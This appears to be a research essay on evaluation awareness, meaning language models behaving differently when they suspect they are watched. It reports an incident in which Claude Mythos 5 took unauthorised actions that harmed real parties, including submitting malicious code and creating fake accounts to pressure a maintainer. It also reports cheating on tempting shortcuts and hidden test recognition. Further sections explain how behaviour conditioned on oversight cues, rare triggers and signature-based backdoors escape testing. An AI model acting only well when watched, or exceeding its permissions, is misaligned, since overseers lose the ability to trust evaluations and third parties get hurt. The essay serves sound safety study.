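Some evidence suggests that awareness of testing matters. In the giraffe experiment, outputs that mentioned testing were less biased than others from the same model, though only a few models produced enough of them to compare. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice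 calls the findings tentative, and this comparison uses a single environment. Still, it suggests that a result for one model may not hold for the next.

Other evidence suggests that stated awareness can be an excuse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

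*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. That information should have reduced attacks if the model had attacked because it sincerely believed the target was simulated.

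These results conflict less than they seem to, because telling a model about a test is different from the model volunteering a suspicion, and a suspicion can push behaviour either way. A model may become more cautious if it expects to be graded on safety, or reckless if it believes nothing is real. An obviously artificial scenario may also cause both the suspicion and the odd behaviour, so that they occur together without either causing the other. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when it was not.

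How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, gives AISI's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 2.3% and 96% figures come from different models and measures, so they don't show a trend. But a rate of 96% leaves hardly any runs for comparison in which the model didn't consider this possibility.

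Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal representations. In 43% of transcripts, a judge concluded that a representation of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results for this effect without that information.

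### How far can behaviour differ?

If a model's actions carry only a little information about whether someone is watching, its behaviour can't depend very much on being watched. Suppose the task is fixed and the two conditions, watched and unwatched, are equally likely. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the condition and the model's action. Then the probability of any outcome can differ between the conditions by at most √(2I):

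1. Let P be the distribution of actions when watched, Q the distribution when unwatched, and R the average of the two. I is then the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, from P to R and from Q to R.
2. Let d be the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any outcome. Because R is halfway between them, its largest difference from each is d/2.
3. Pinsker's inequality states that such a divergence is at least twice the square of the largest difference. Each one is therefore at least 2(d/2)² = d²/2.
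4. So I is at least d²/2, and d is at most √(2I).

Even a very small amount of information allows a large difference in behavior between watched and unwatched runs. With 0.02 nats, the limit on that difference is √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A real model could come close to this limit. For example, if a model sabotages its work in 40% of watched runs and 60% of unwatched ones, I is 0.0201 nats.

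*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the data-processing inequality to extend the bound from a model's actions to its interaction history, provided that the model can learn which condition it is in only from that history. The paper also shows that if each action's harm is scored from 0 to B, the average harm can differ between conditions by at most B√(2I). This requires an action to be equally harmful in both conditions. Otherwise, a model that deletes files equally often in a sandbox and on a real server would have I = 0 but still do all its damage on the server.

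The bound is hard to use as a safety guarantee because it needs an upper limit on I, and a probe gives only a lower limit. For a language model in exact arithmetic, the states for a watched and an unwatched prompt almost always differ, so they contain the full ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information about the condition. The bound is then 118 percentage points, which excludes nothing because it is above 100. Heidari and colleagues reported 0.04 nats, but that figure can't be used for I because it relates a probe's scores to what models said, not the condition to what they did.

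Averaging over prompts can also hide a model's response to oversight. Suppose a model ignores oversight on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the remaining one it always behaves well when watched and always behaves badly when not. That prompt contributes ln 2 nats of mutual information, but the average over all 1,000 is only 0.0007 nats. Being watched changes the average rate of bad behaviour by only 0.1 percentage points, though it changes the rate on that one prompt by 100. If that prompt is the one that offers a chance to do serious damage, the average hides the most important case.

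Comparing outputs on pairs of prompts has the same weakness. A researcher who tested 1,000 random pairs would miss a dependence this rare 37% of the time, and would need about 3,000 pairs to reduce that to 5%. Researchers can test more efficiently by concentrating on prompts where a model with bad intentions would have something to gain.

### Training a model not to notice

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether training can remove a model's access to "regime" cues, which indicate the condition the model is in. A small network learns to predict the condition from the model's final-layer state at the last token, while the model learns to do its task and make that prediction fail. A setting controls how strongly training pushes the model to make the prediction fail.

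The paper tried this on a Qwen model and a Llama model, with three bad behaviours that each depended on a cue in the prompt. The models agreed with a false claim if the prompt suggested a flat-earther, wrote insecure code if the prompt mentioned a certain year, or revealed a memorised secret if it indicated a debugging mode. None of these cues is a sign of oversight, but each affects whether the model behaves badly, as a sign of oversight could.

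The results were mixed. In Qwen, the method stopped the model from revealing the secret at about the strength where the guesser's accuracy fell to chance, as the theory would suggest. It had no effect on the insecure code at any strength. On the false claim, the guesser's accuracy fell to chance at about half the maximum strength, but the model kept agreeing with the flat-earther until close to the maximum. In Llama, all three bad behaviours disappeared at moderate strengths and came back at higher ones.

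In the flat-earther case, the cue still reached the output by some route the guesser couldn't read. The experiments are small, and each measured bad behaviour with one fixed prompt, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would work.

### Cues that never varied

Ordinary training may not have shaped how the model responds to signs of oversight. If trainers watch every episode, a policy that always complies receives exactly the same reward as one that complies only when watched.

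A model can come to depend on a sign of oversight even if nothing in its training data rewards using it. Suppose a model has two weights, b and c, and outputs b + cM, where M is 1 when someone is watching and 0 otherwise. The right output is always 3. If M is 1 in every training example, training can determine only the sum b + c. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, because they have the same effect on the error, so if both start at 0, they both end at 1.5. After training, the model gives the right answer when M is 1, but its output falls to 1.5 when M is 0. A penalty on large weights wouldn't help, because 1.5 and 1.5 have the smallest sum of squares of any two numbers that add up to 3.

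A large model could end up at either extreme or anywhere in between, depending on what it had already learned. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained only on monitored episodes can end up complying only when it is watched.

The obvious remedy is to vary the cue and reward the same behaviour either way. In the two-weight model, adding examples with M = 0 and a target of 3 forces c to 0. But trainers have to score those episodes, so the remedy works only if the model can't detect that they are being watched. It also covers only the cues that the trainers thought to vary, as does consistency training.

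### Triggers that testing cannot find

All these methods assume that researchers can produce the cue. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this assumption can fail when someone has hidden a trigger in a model.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The construction adds a component to a well-behaved model that checks each input for a valid signature and changes the output if it finds one. Without the secret key, a tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will find such an input.

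Someone who could read the weights might still notice the component that does the checking. But the researchers also proved that, for certain simple networks and under a further cryptographic assumption, a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector with the weights and the training data.

The theorem is about sabotage by whoever trains the model, and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such triggers. Most signs of oversight are also easier to fake than a signature, since anyone can type "this is a test". A sign that nobody is testing can be harder to fake. If a model misbehaved only after seeing a signed message that its saboteur released once the model was in use, testers without the key could not create the unwatched condition, so they could only compare prompts that the model would treat as watched.
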